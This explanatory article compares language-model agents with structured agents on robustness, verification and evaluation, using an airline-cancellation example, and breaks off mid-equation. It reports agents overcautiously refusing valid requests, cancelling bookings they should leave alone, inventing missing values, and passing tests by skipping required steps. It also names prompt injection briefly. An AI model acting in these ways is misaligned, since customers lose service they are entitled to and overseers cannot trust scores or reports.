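# How Language-Model Agents Fail, and Whether Structured Agents Are More Robust

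## Language-model agents, structured agents and the meaning of robustness

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and carries it out, until its task is done or something stops it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), counts self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation as agents. In recent years, though, the word has mostly come to mean the language-model agent, in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) repeatedly reads what has happened so far and picks the next action. An older tradition builds agents with structured architectures, in which the choice of action follows explicit rules, plans, states or symbolic knowledge that a person can inspect. In a hybrid, a language model and a structured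 component share the decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether structured agents, the older kind, are more robust than language-model agents. Advocates say they fail less often and more predictably under stress and attack. Others reply that structure only shifts failures to situations the designers did not foresee, and that newer language models have closed much of the gap. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), partly supports both views. It reports that symbolic agents were often robust inside the conditions their designers planned for and brittle outside them. The robustness of structured agents therefore depends heavily on domain coverage, the share of situations met in use that an agent's rules or model provide for.

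### One cancellation, handled by two agents

τ²-bench is a test suite in which one language model plays a customer and the agent under test replies, using tools that read and change a simulated database. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, sets out the cancellation policy for its airline. The agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, if the airline has called off the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if insurance covers the customer's reason. The customer must not have used any part of the trip.

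Suppose a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket at 10:00 on 14 May. At 15:00 on 15 May, the customer asks to cancel it and says that someone at the airline has already approved this. The booking is 29 hours old, so the agent should refuse.

A language-model agent starts with a context, the text that the model will read. The context contains the policy in English, the current time, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The harness, the software around the model, sends this context to the model, which returns a tool call, written as text, asking for the details of the reservation. The model can't access the database itself, so the harness runs the call, adds the returned record to the context and calls the model again. This time the output might be a refusal addressed to the customer or a call to the cancellation tool. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message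 or the harness enforces a stopping rule. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, mentions a cap on the number of rounds as a common rule.

No step in this loop requires subtracting one time from the other, so any comparison happens inside the model. Winikoff examined recorded runs of a very similar task and found that two models from 2025, Qwen3-Max and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got it wrong. Qwen3-Max had used the date but not the hour.

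A structured agent needs some help before it can start, because a customer's sentence is not yet a goal. A web form can supply the goal, or a language model can translate the message. From there a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which holds explicit beliefs and goals and commits to plans from a written library, works through fixed steps. Its belief store contains the reservation record and the time. Its library contains rules that *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) writes as φ[α]ψ: plan α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ when the agent believes φ. For the airline:

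- ψ: reservation R is cancelled.
- φ: the customer has used no part of R, and R is under 24 hours old, or the airline called off the flight, or the cabin is business, or insurance covers the reason.
- α: call the cancellation tool for R, then tell the customer.

When the agent receives the goal, it collects the plans written for that goal. AgentSpeak, a standard BDI language, calls these plans relevant. The agent then keeps those whose condition φ follows from its current beliefs. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) calls these plans applicable. The agent picks one and carries it out. In the example, 29 is not less than 24 and no other clause holds, so the plan is not applicable. The agent either halts or uses another rule that its programmer wrote for refusals.

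If the booking had been 20 hours old, the agent would have called the tool and then checked the database again. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning cycle in full. In that cycle, the agent adds whatever it newly perceives to its beliefs, deletes beliefs that it no longer perceives to be true, and treats each change as an event that may trigger further plans. The agent would therefore delete the belief "R is active" and add "R is cancelled".

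The customer's talk of approval has no effect on this agent, because none of its conditions mention approval. This illustrates the advocates' case, but also the sceptics', since the agent would behave the same way if a supervisor really had approved an exception.

### The main families of structured agent

BDI agents grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people form intentions and stick to them. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) argue that an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, using the example of air-traffic control, where their system OASIS was then being tested at Sydney airport. An agent needs beliefs because it senses only fragments of its environment, such as wind readings from a few aircraft, and what it believes may be false. It needs desires because its objectives can conflict. It needs intentions because the world changes while it recomputes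 the best action at every step, but if it runs a plan to the end without reconsidering, it may finish something that no longer matters. The agent therefore stores a commitment and drops it under stated conditions. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent by what those conditions are. A blindly committed agent refuses belief changes that conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent gives up a commitment when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change.

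A cognitive architecture is a fixed general design for memory, reasoning and action selection, usually modelled on human thought. *Cognitive Architectures*, an online survey chapter, describes the two best-known, Soar and ACT-R. Both store know-how as if-then rules called productions. Soar moves between states by choosing operators. When no operator applies, it reaches an impasse, sets a subgoal to resolve it, and compiles the reasoning that worked into a new rule. ACT-R fires one production about every 50 milliseconds and keeps facts in a separate memory. Each fact has an activation B = ln(Σ t^−d), where t is the time since each past use and d is about 0.5, so recent and frequent use make a fact easier to retrieve. Retrieval is probabilistic, so a structured agent can behave differently on two identical occasions.

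To use a classical planner, a programmer describes each action by its preconditions and effects, and gives a starting state and a goal. For instance, cancelling R requires that R be active and eligible, and its effect is that R is no longer active and a refund is due. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It can find a sequence that nobody wrote down, which a BDI agent confined to its plan library cannot do. However, someone must describe every relevant action correctly, and the search may take very long.

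In a finite-state machine, which is simpler still, the agent is always in one of a fixed set of states (waiting for a customer number, checking eligibility, cancelling), and written rules determine which state each event moves it to. Large machines become hard to change because a new state may need transitions to and from many others. Behaviour trees, which spread from video games to robotics, reduce this problem by arranging conditions and actions as the leaves of a tree. The program re-evaluates the tree from the top many times a second, and each leaf returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first failure, while a fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds. For example, a fallback node in an airline agent could try "cancel if eligible" first and, if that fails, "explain the refusal".

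### From a free loop to a fixed program

Few working systems are at either extreme. Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process, from workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps and calls a model at some of them. An airline workflow might use one model call to classify a message as a cancellation, change or refund, pass it to a branch written for that case, and check the outcome in code before continuing. Such a workflow is a finite-state machine that calls a language model in some of its states. Arunkumar and colleagues see practice moving toward this design, with developers specifying the transitions and models making local decisions.

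In other hybrids, the symbolic program is in control. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) places model calls inside ASTRA, an established BDI programming toolkit. ChatBDI, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, joins a language model to Jason, an implementation of AgentSpeak. Winikoff adds two more arrangements. In one, the model is in control and calls symbolic modules as tools. In the other, the two are peers that call each other. Because the airline's work is mostly conversation, he prefers to put the model in control there and add a symbolic policy check just before any action.

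In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) reduce the model's role further. Their agents, built to operate biomedical software, generate no text. Ordinary code turns the user's request and the tool's description into multiple-choice questions, and a neural network returns a probability for each option. If the request lacks a value that the tool requires, the agent is meant to ask for it.

At the far end, the running system contains no language model. Winikoff suggests that when a task needs no conversation, developers can have a language model write the program, then test or verify it and deploy it without the model. For most designs in between, it is more informative to ask which decisions the model makes than whether the system counts as structured.

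### Five properties that people run together

Claims that one design is "more robust" often slide between properties that can come apart.

| Property | The question, put to the airline agent |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can it handle this request under normal conditions? |
| Reliability | Does it succeed each time the same request arrives under the same conditions? |
| Robustness | How well does its performance hold up when wording, tools, surroundings or other parties depart from normal? |
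| Determinism | Does the same input always give the same output? |
| Soundness | Is every answer correct relative to the agent's formal model of the policy? |

Terminology varies between papers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness and predictability, and reports safety separately. "Reliability" in the table is closest to that paper's "consistency", though the two are not the same.

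Two agents with the same capability score can differ in consistency. Suppose both succeed 90% of the time on average, but one always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance on every task. Over four attempts at each task, the first agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and the second does so on only about 66% (0.9⁴). Benchmarks report this figure as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts, and *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses it with k = 4. Rabanser and colleagues instead score each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so a high consistency score alone does not show that an agent works.

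The distinction between accuracy and reliability matters because gains in accuracy have not brought similar gains in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, while the study's overall reliability score rose only slightly.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under a perturbation (a controlled change to the agent's input, tools or environment) divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. On Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public leaderboard that uses this measure, an agent with 44.6% accuracy scores 0.98 for robustness and one with 83.1% accuracy scores 0.94. The weaker agent loses a smaller share of its accuracy, but when testers reword the requests, it still solves only about 44% of tasks, against about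 77% for the other. The claim that structured agents are more robust may therefore mean that they lose a smaller share of their accuracy under perturbation or that they solve more tasks under it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Determinism and structure do not always go together. Language models usually choose among possible next words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where the models allowed this, but results still varied between runs. They point to rounding differences in parallel arithmetic and to changes in server load. Yet the agents that Tzanis and Klontzas built around neural networks give the same output for the same input on the same hardware and software. Their best agent was completely right on 93.9% of 1,952 requests, and under those conditions it will repeat its errors on the other 6.1%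 every time.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) provides a clearer case of an agent component that is deterministic and wrong. A language model translated the τ²-bench airline policy into 16 coded rules, each able to block a change to the database. Two of the rules were corrected after an audit against the benchmark's reference solutions. One of them had treated a swap of LaGuardia for JFK, both New York airports, as a change of destination, which the policy forbids. Without the correction, the rule would have blocked that swap every time a customer requested it.

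The rule engine in that story was arguably sound, because each refusal followed from the rules, but the rules described the airline incorrectly. Soundness is always relative to a formal model, and so are the formal guarantees that structured designs can offer.

### Kinds of stress

Conditions can depart from "normal" in several ways, and an agent that handles one may fail under another. The mildest is noise, such as rephrased requests, missing details and typing errors. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of every task, reasoning that an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" should also understand "end my plan". A structured agent encounters noise of this kind only at the step that translates words into goals, so a comparison that gives it a clean goal does not test it against that noise.

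Tools can also break. The same researchers made API, login and tool-call faults occur with a probability of 20%. An agent's surroundings can change even when nothing breaks, as when a supplier renames a field or a date arrives in a new format. These changes can cause written rules to fail. A rule that looks for "created_at" finds nothing once the field is called "booking_time", whereas a language model may well still identify the right field.

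Length alone makes a task harder. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, all the steps in a 100-step task succeed only about 37% of the time. Both language-model and structured agents can do better by noticing and repairing errors as they work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found that reported gains often hide recurring failures in tool use, planning and long-running work.

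The other two kinds involve people. A customer who falsely says that the airline has approved a cancellation is giving misleading information, perhaps in good faith. A deliberate attacker studies the agent and keeps trying until something works, for example by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read (prompt injection). Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements. Good scores against accidents are therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist attackers, who look for rare inputs that cause failure but barely change an average score.

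### Visible and silent failure

Whether an agent fails visibly or silently can matter more than how often it fails. A failure is visible when the BDI agent has no applicable plan, the planner reports that no plan exists, or the harness runs out of rounds. In a silent failure, the agent takes a plausible but wrong action, such as cancelling a 29-hour-old booking and politely confirming the cancellation, and the error may go unnoticed until somebody checks the accounts.

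Language-model agents fail both visibly and in ways that are harder to notice. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave network-troubleshooting agents problem reports of varying quality. When the reports lacked detail, an agent labelled CC-Baseline ran out of turns in 49% of runs, a failure an operator would notice, and its outcome score fell from 0.870 to 0.283. An agent built on ReAct, a loop that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, submitted a diagnosis in nearly every run, but its reasoning was the least grounded in evidence of the three agents tested.

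Qwen3-Max failed 7 of the 50 airline runs that Winikoff examined. In three, it changed or cancelled something it should have left alone. In another three, it refused a valid request or handed the customer to a human unnecessarily. The seventh may not be a real failure, since the agent's answer seems to follow the policy even though the benchmark marked it wrong. So even for a plain language-model loop, about half of the failures were on the cautious side, although seven cases are far too few to establish a rate.

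Structure can turn silent failures into visible ones. Tzanis and Klontzas gave their structured agents 174 requests that lacked a required value. The agents picked the right tool and reported the gap in 86% to 94% of cases, depending on the network inside them. Ordinary language-model agents did so in at most 5.7% of cases, and the worst of them invented the missing value in 62%. The comparison covered only models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so it does not show what the strongest models would do. Each structured agent still failed silently in a handful of cases, filling the gap with another value from the request.

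A fixed rule can also produce a plausible but wrong action. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent program with the rule "after a cancellation, take the earliest feasible replacement flight". The program picks a flight that costs more than the customer has authorised. A separate check blocks the purchase, so the result is an error message instead of an unauthorised charge.

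Visible failures also cause harm. The customer who was refused a swap to LaGuardia sees the refusal but cannot tell that the rule behind it is mistaken. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) therefore sorts failed airline conversations by what the agent did. It first looks for forbidden changes to the database, and separates these from unmet valid requests and from safe terminations.

Failures are hardest to notice when a test records them as successes. τ²-bench scores a run by the final state of the database and the agent's closing communication, so an agent can skip a required step and still earn a perfect 1.0, as *Willful Disobedience* (2026) points out. *Beyond Task Completion* calls this corrupt success. Its opposite is grounded success, a correct result reached by following the required procedure. An agent that cancels bookings without checking eligibility gets the right result when a booking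 is eligible, but it will also cancel ineligible ones.

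## What each design can guarantee in principle

A programmer can build the airline agent so that it never cancels a booking without first checking eligibility. Writing the policy into a language model's prompt does not guarantee this, because a prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others. This is the main theoretical argument for structure, and it is correct, but the guarantee's practical value depends on what it covers and how often a language-model agent would go wrong without it.

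### What a proof about an agent establishes

A classical planner is sound if every plan it returns would work in its formal model. A separate program can check whether a given plan works in that model, whether a search program, a person or a language model wrote it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) uses a checker called VAL. Such a checker starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, confirming that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects. It then tests whether the final state meets the goal. If the formal model allows refunds only for cancelled reservations, a plan that refunds a reservation and then cancels it fails at the first action.

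Soundness alone is easy to guarantee, because a planner that returns "no plan found" for every problem never returns a wrong plan. Users also want completeness, meaning that the planner finds a plan whenever one exists, but on hard problems the search can take longer than anyone will wait.

A BDI agent offers a more local assurance through the conditions on its plans, which *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) calls guards. If only one plan contains the cancellation tool, the agent checks that plan's guard before every cancellation, whatever the customer has said. But it normally checks the guard when it selects the plan, so a plan that first waits an hour for the customer's confirmation could cancel a booking that has passed the 24-hour limit in the meantime.

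Guards also make decisions traceable. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses a goal-plan tree, which lists an agent's goals, the alternative ways of achieving each one, their conditions and the resulting actions. A program can use this tree to trace a refusal to the condition that failed, such as the booking being 29 hours old. A language model can also give reasons, but these are more generated text and are not guaranteed to match what produced the action. Winikoff gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a ranked list of duties for a search-and-rescue drone. In one of six situations, the model recommended staying with an injured civilian, although the list ranked checking on a newly found civilian higher. Its closing summary then gave the priorities in the correct order, contradicting its recommendation.

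Formal verification covers all of an agent's possible runs. In model checking, a program explores every state that the agent can reach and tests a property in each. The BDI language GWENDOLEN belongs to a framework built for this purpose. For the airline, the property φ might be that whenever the agent calls the cancellation tool for R, it believes that R is eligible. The model M consists of the agent's program plus assumptions about what its sensors and tools can return. A successful check establishes M ⊨ φ, which means that φ holds in every execution of M. The result applies to the real airline only if M includes everything that can happen there that affects whether φ holds, and the proof gives no evidence that it does.

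Suppose the database stores booking times in UTC while the agent's clock shows Los Angeles time, which is seven hours behind in May. The 29-hour-old booking looks 22 hours old, so the verified agent cancels it. The theorem still holds because the agent believed the booking was eligible.

Proofs can also cover part of a language-model agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for such agents, with a harness. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the harness's security theorems, which concern what data can influence which results. The theorems are probabilistic because language models are, and they apply to the program that calls the model. They can therefore set limits on what a bad output affects, but not on how often outputs are bad.

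Verifying an agent's whole plan is much harder. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model checking becomes intractable as plans grow longer and mention more things, and that no study it includes reaches the hundreds of actions a realistic software task may need. Static analysis, which inspects a workflow without running it, requires a workflow fixed in advance, so it can't check the plan of an agent that makes it up as it goes.

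### What the formal model leaves out

Two old problems explain why a formal model rarely matches the world completely. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the first, the frame problem, in 1969. A logical statement that cancelling booking R makes it inactive does not imply that the customer's other booking stays active. Someone has to add a separate statement for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 20 actions and 100 facts, that means nearly 2,000 statements.

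Classical planners avoid this by assuming that whatever an action's description does not mention stays the same. This convention works well and makes planning practical, but the assumption can be false. For example, if cancelling an outbound flight automatically voids the return ticket and the description omits this, the planner can produce a plan in which the customer flies home on a void ticket.

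The qualification problem, which McCarthy also named, is harder to solve. No finite list of an action's preconditions is complete. Turning the key starts a car, unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or, in McCarthy's example, there is a potato in the tailpipe. Logicians have worked out several ways for an agent to assume that nothing unusual is going on until it learns otherwise. This lets the agent act even though its list remains incomplete.

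Dignum and Dignum (2025), who advocate structured agents, warn in *Agentifying Agentic AI* against treating social norms as hard constraints, because a norm's importance shows when people decide to break it. For example, people accept that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. Dignum and Dignum also doubt that language models learn such exceptions reliably, since violations are rare and varied. Both designs therefore struggle with unforeseen cases, though they tend to fail differently. A rule-based agent either applies its rules anyway or has no rule that applies, while a language model nearly always produces some answer.

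Knowledge also takes a lot of work to write. *HARMONIC* (2024) describes a control system for robots that builds on the cognitive architecture OntoAgent. It relies on a world model of 9,000 concepts and a lexicon of about 25,000 word and phrase senses. Winikoff would add symbolic components only where expertise, time and money are available.

Language models have reduced the effort this work takes. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model draft the description of a domain, including its actions, preconditions and effects, and that human experts correct and approve it once. The guarantee then depends on how carefully the experts check the description. The rule that treated LaGuardia and JFK as different destinations began as a language model's translation of the airline's policy.

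### Too many paths to test

Developers who cannot verify an agent usually test it, but BDI agents are hard to test. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the ways such a program can run. They assumed the usual method of handling failure, where an agent whose plan fails tries another applicable plan for the same goal.

Suppose a goal has two plans, each consisting of one action, a or b. Without retries, there are two successful runs, a alone and b alone. With retries there are four, because a can fail before b succeeds, or b can fail before a succeeds. Now suppose each plan contains two subgoals, with two plans for each subgoal, and an action before, between and after the subgoals. The number of ways to complete a plan is the product of the numbers of ways to achieve its subgoals, so the extra runs from retries multiply at each layer.

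| Layers of goals | Actions in the program | Successful paths without retries | Successful paths with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 | about 6.33 × 10¹² |

An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 × 10⁹ paths. Real agents are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a workflow with 57 goals from the carmaker Daimler. The workflow had 294,912 successful paths without retries. With retries, the estimate ranged from about 10¹² to 3 × 10²⁰, depending on the number of actions in each lowest-level plan.

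The same retries make the agent much more robust. In a program with three layers, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, a 5% failure rate for each action makes the whole task fail 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% of the time with them. But if the agent has a 5% chance of finding no applicable plan each time it looks for one, the task fails 12.8% of the time even with retries. Retries therefore help far more with failed actions than with gaps in the plan library, which is the domain coverage problem again. The calculation also assumes that actions fail independently. If every plan depends on the same broken reservation server, trying a second or third plan helps little.

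Testing every path is a very strict standard. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, used branch coverage instead, which requires only that the tests take every branch at least once. The 62-action program then needs 141 tests, which is feasible. Winikoff regards branch coverage as a minimum, because an agent's behaviour can depend on what it has already tried. An ordinary program of the same size with one exception handler needs at most 122 tests, and BDI programs were harder to test at three of the four sizes compared.

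The number of paths is a bigger obstacle to some guarantees than to others. A guard directly in front of the cancellation tool works on all six trillion paths, because the agent always evaluates it at the same point. A check at a single point can't guarantee a property that depends on the order of events, such as "no customer ends up with neither a flight nor a refund". This doesn't give language-model agents an advantage, since they have no plan tree from which to count paths. Winikoff and Cranefield compare BDI agents to pilots and surgeons, whose behaviour nobody can assure in every situation either, and recommend putting safety precautions into the surrounding system.

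### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software then draws one of them, with temperature controlling how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same output. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of commercial services still varies.

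The remaining variation comes from rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison, says nearly all such services are nondeterministic primarily because load, and therefore batch size, varies.

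Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this changes a token by running a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the two best scores were nearly tied. Repeating the run with the text alone changed nothing. Even a rate this small can affect many long answers, because one different token can change everything after it. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

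Operators can make a model's output more deterministic, but the methods have drawbacks. Using more precise 32-bit numbers removed every change in the 32,640-position test, but it needs about twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit numbers also nearly eliminate the differences in output that come from changing the type or number of graphics chips. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to separate its two best scores, which reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

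Determinism helps with debugging and audits, but it does not make an answer correct. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that identical output is the wrong target for most purposes. They count two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use. For the airline, two refusals worded differently are equivalent, but a refusal and a cancellation are not. Their design lets the model's output vary, but a result becomes official only if it passes an exit check with fixed conditions. The check has to come before any action that nobody can undo.

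### How errors add up over a long task

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model should not direct a task whose structure is already known. Its example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. A three-line loop visits all eight pages, whereas a model that chooses every next step may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early. Each choice carries some risk of error, so the chance of a faultless run falls as the task gets longer. A stronger model makes that chance fall more slowly but does not stop it from falling.

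Code prevents this kind of error, but not errors within the steps. If each of the eight summaries is right 99% of the time, all eight are right about 92% of the time, no matter how reliable the loop is. Qi and colleagues also concede that a model-directed agent may be better suited to exploratory work with no known structure.

The earlier agent that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999, and it completes about 90% of those tasks (0.999¹⁰⁰). By comparison, a structured agent that never errs inside its formal model, but whose model covers 85% of the tasks that arrive, is sure to complete only that 85%.

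| Agent | Success per step | Success on 100-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent without repair | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Language-model agent that repairs 90% of errors | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Structured agent with 85% domain coverage | 1, on tasks it covers | 0.85 |

With these figures, the language-model agent overtakes the structured one once it repairs about 84% of its errors. On tasks of up to 16 steps, it is ahead even if it repairs none.

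The most important assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the 1% error rate is an average, with no errors in nine tasks out of ten and a 10% chance of failure at each step in the tenth. The agent then completes 90% of its tasks without any repair, because the errors are all in the remaining tenth. The same per-step error rate can therefore produce a success rate of 37% or 90%, depending on how the errors are distributed, so the per-step rate alone is a poor predictor of how an agent will do on long tasks.

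Repair raises the same issue. A 90% repair rate is plausible if the checker's mistakes have little to do with the worker's. If one model does both jobs, it may well accept its own errors. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was no better at verifying solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle than at producing them. Having it criticise its own solutions made the results worse, because it rejected correct ones. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* mentions a later language-model critic with up to 90% recall and no false alarms, but also warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when reviewing it.

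The calculation's other simplifications do not all favour the same design. It treats every unrepaired error as fatal, although some do no harm. It keeps the success rate constant, although Qi and colleagues note that models make poorer use of early information as the context grows. It also favours the structured agent by counting the risk of missing knowledge once per task, while counting the language-model agent's risk of error at every step. If each of the 100 steps could bring an unforeseen situation, the structured agent would need about 99.84% coverage per step to reach 85% overall. The calculation also assumes that the structured agent's goals have been translated from the customer's words without error.

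The remaining failures also differ in severity. When the structured agent's model has a gap, the agent may halt, whereas the language-model agent's remaining failures are errors it did not catch. Dignum and Dignum argue that a wrong action is in some sense worse than none. A user can deal with a halted agent at once, but other agents may act on a wrong result for many steps before anyone notices, and someone must then work out what to undo. An airline could therefore reasonably prefer the agent that scores 0.85.

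### Which component should have the last word

Most researchers in this debate want some kind of hybrid, but they disagree about whether the language model or the symbolic component should take precedence when the two conflict.

Sergei Nirenburg, Marjorie McShane and their colleagues, who develop OntoAgent, hold that symbolic reasoning should keep control of an agent's decisions. In *HARMONIC*, a symbolic layer interprets what the robot perceives, ranks its goals and plans, and selects and monitors its actions, while a lower layer controls movement. Panels display the reasoning as it happens. A language model can help such an agent with tasks such as wording, but it does not choose the agent's actions. This design gives people the most to inspect but also depends most heavily on the hand-built knowledge described above.

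Dignum and Dignum make a similar argument. They describe traditional agents as controllable but limited. They call systems built on language models "very robust", meaning that they always produce some result, but say these systems can also be very unreliable. They propose starting from a traditional agent and letting a language model handle specific parts, such as the practical details of a complex action, while the agent checks the result.

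Their larger complaint is that current systems neglect the results of decades of research on multi-agent systems. They judge six of ten established concepts to be absent or rarely used, including explicit beliefs and intentions, norms, negotiation and trust. They find the other four, among them communication protocols, only in a shallow or improvised form. In one example, someone would rather avoid a visitor, so that person's agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. Formal message types distinguish "tell me if you know" from "find out for me". Without them, a host's agent that works in plain English might ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know. The example is good, but the paper relies on cases like this and reports no measurements.

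In Kambhampati and colleagues' LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics are sound verifiers that test correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess matters such as style. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the loop repeats. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

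The critics therefore provide soundness, while completeness depends on whether the model ever generates a good plan. On a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names, the system solved only about 10% of problems, but every plan it returned was "guaranteed correct by its model". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tried the same arrangement with o1, an early reasoning model. o1 generated better plans than older models and seemed to benefit more from the verifier's feedback, but on its own it could not guarantee that its plans were correct.

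Kambhampati and colleagues also claim that language models cannot plan by themselves. This empirical claim rests on evidence from models of 2024 and earlier. Even if the claim is false, there is reason to use a verifier, because a planner that is nearly always right still comes without a guarantee. LLM-Modulo is weaker in that somebody must build the hard critics, which is possible only where correctness has a formal test. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that for problems like space-mission planning, each critic can at best certify that it has no objection.

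Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic systems that use neural networks to recognise patterns and classical methods to plan and reason. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he welcomes a robotics study in which such a hybrid beat purely neural systems on a stacking puzzle. But he adds that the approach is "not a panacea", and that this hybrid was purpose-built, whereas he would like a general system that works out what each situation requires.

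Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) makes the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton concludes from seventy years of research that such knowledge helps at first but later holds a field back. Search and learning are general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper, and they eventually outperformed knowledge-based methods in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the pattern continues, a hand-written plan library is a temporary advantage. The argument applies less clearly to classical planners, since they rely on search, but it still applies to the knowledge that people write for them.

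Sutton's argument is about performance, and even very high performance doesn't prove that an agent's next action will be correct. Better training might raise the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.9999, at which point an agent would complete 99% of 100-step tasks without any repair. But that still wouldn't guarantee that the next booking it cancels is eligible. The lack of a guarantee may hardly matter to an airline, which loses a few hundred dollars on a wrongful refund, but it matters much more in air-traffic control, where a single error can kill people.

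## Why a fair comparison is difficult

Researchers run experiments to find out how often each kind of agent fails in practice, because a proof can't show this. Suppose an airline tests two cancellation agents, and the BDI agent gets 90% of requests right while the language-model agent gets 80%. The difference may come from the architecture, but it may also come from the knowledge that programmers gave each agent, the choice of requests, the marking scheme or luck.

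### What is being compared

An agent's score depends on the whole system, including the model, the harness, the tools and the test environment. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state which parts belong to the candidate being tested and which stay fixed. If two models run in the same harness, a gap between their scores is evidence about the models, at least within that harness, but if each has a harness tuned for it, the gap is evidence about each model and its harness combined.

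The choice of harness can decide which agent scores higher. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% in the original harness to 28.7% in the shared one, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. A structured agent that solved 50% of these tasks would therefore score below GPT-4o in the original harness but above it in the shared one. A fair test gives the language model a harness that suits it, and preferably more than one.

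Swapping one component often changes other things too. Suppose a team replaces the model's choice of action with a BDI controller and also adds a tool that hands difficult customers to a human. Success rises from 60% to 75%. The team then runs the old controller with the new tool and gets 72%, so the tool accounts for 12 of the 15 points. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, write this split as

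μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)]

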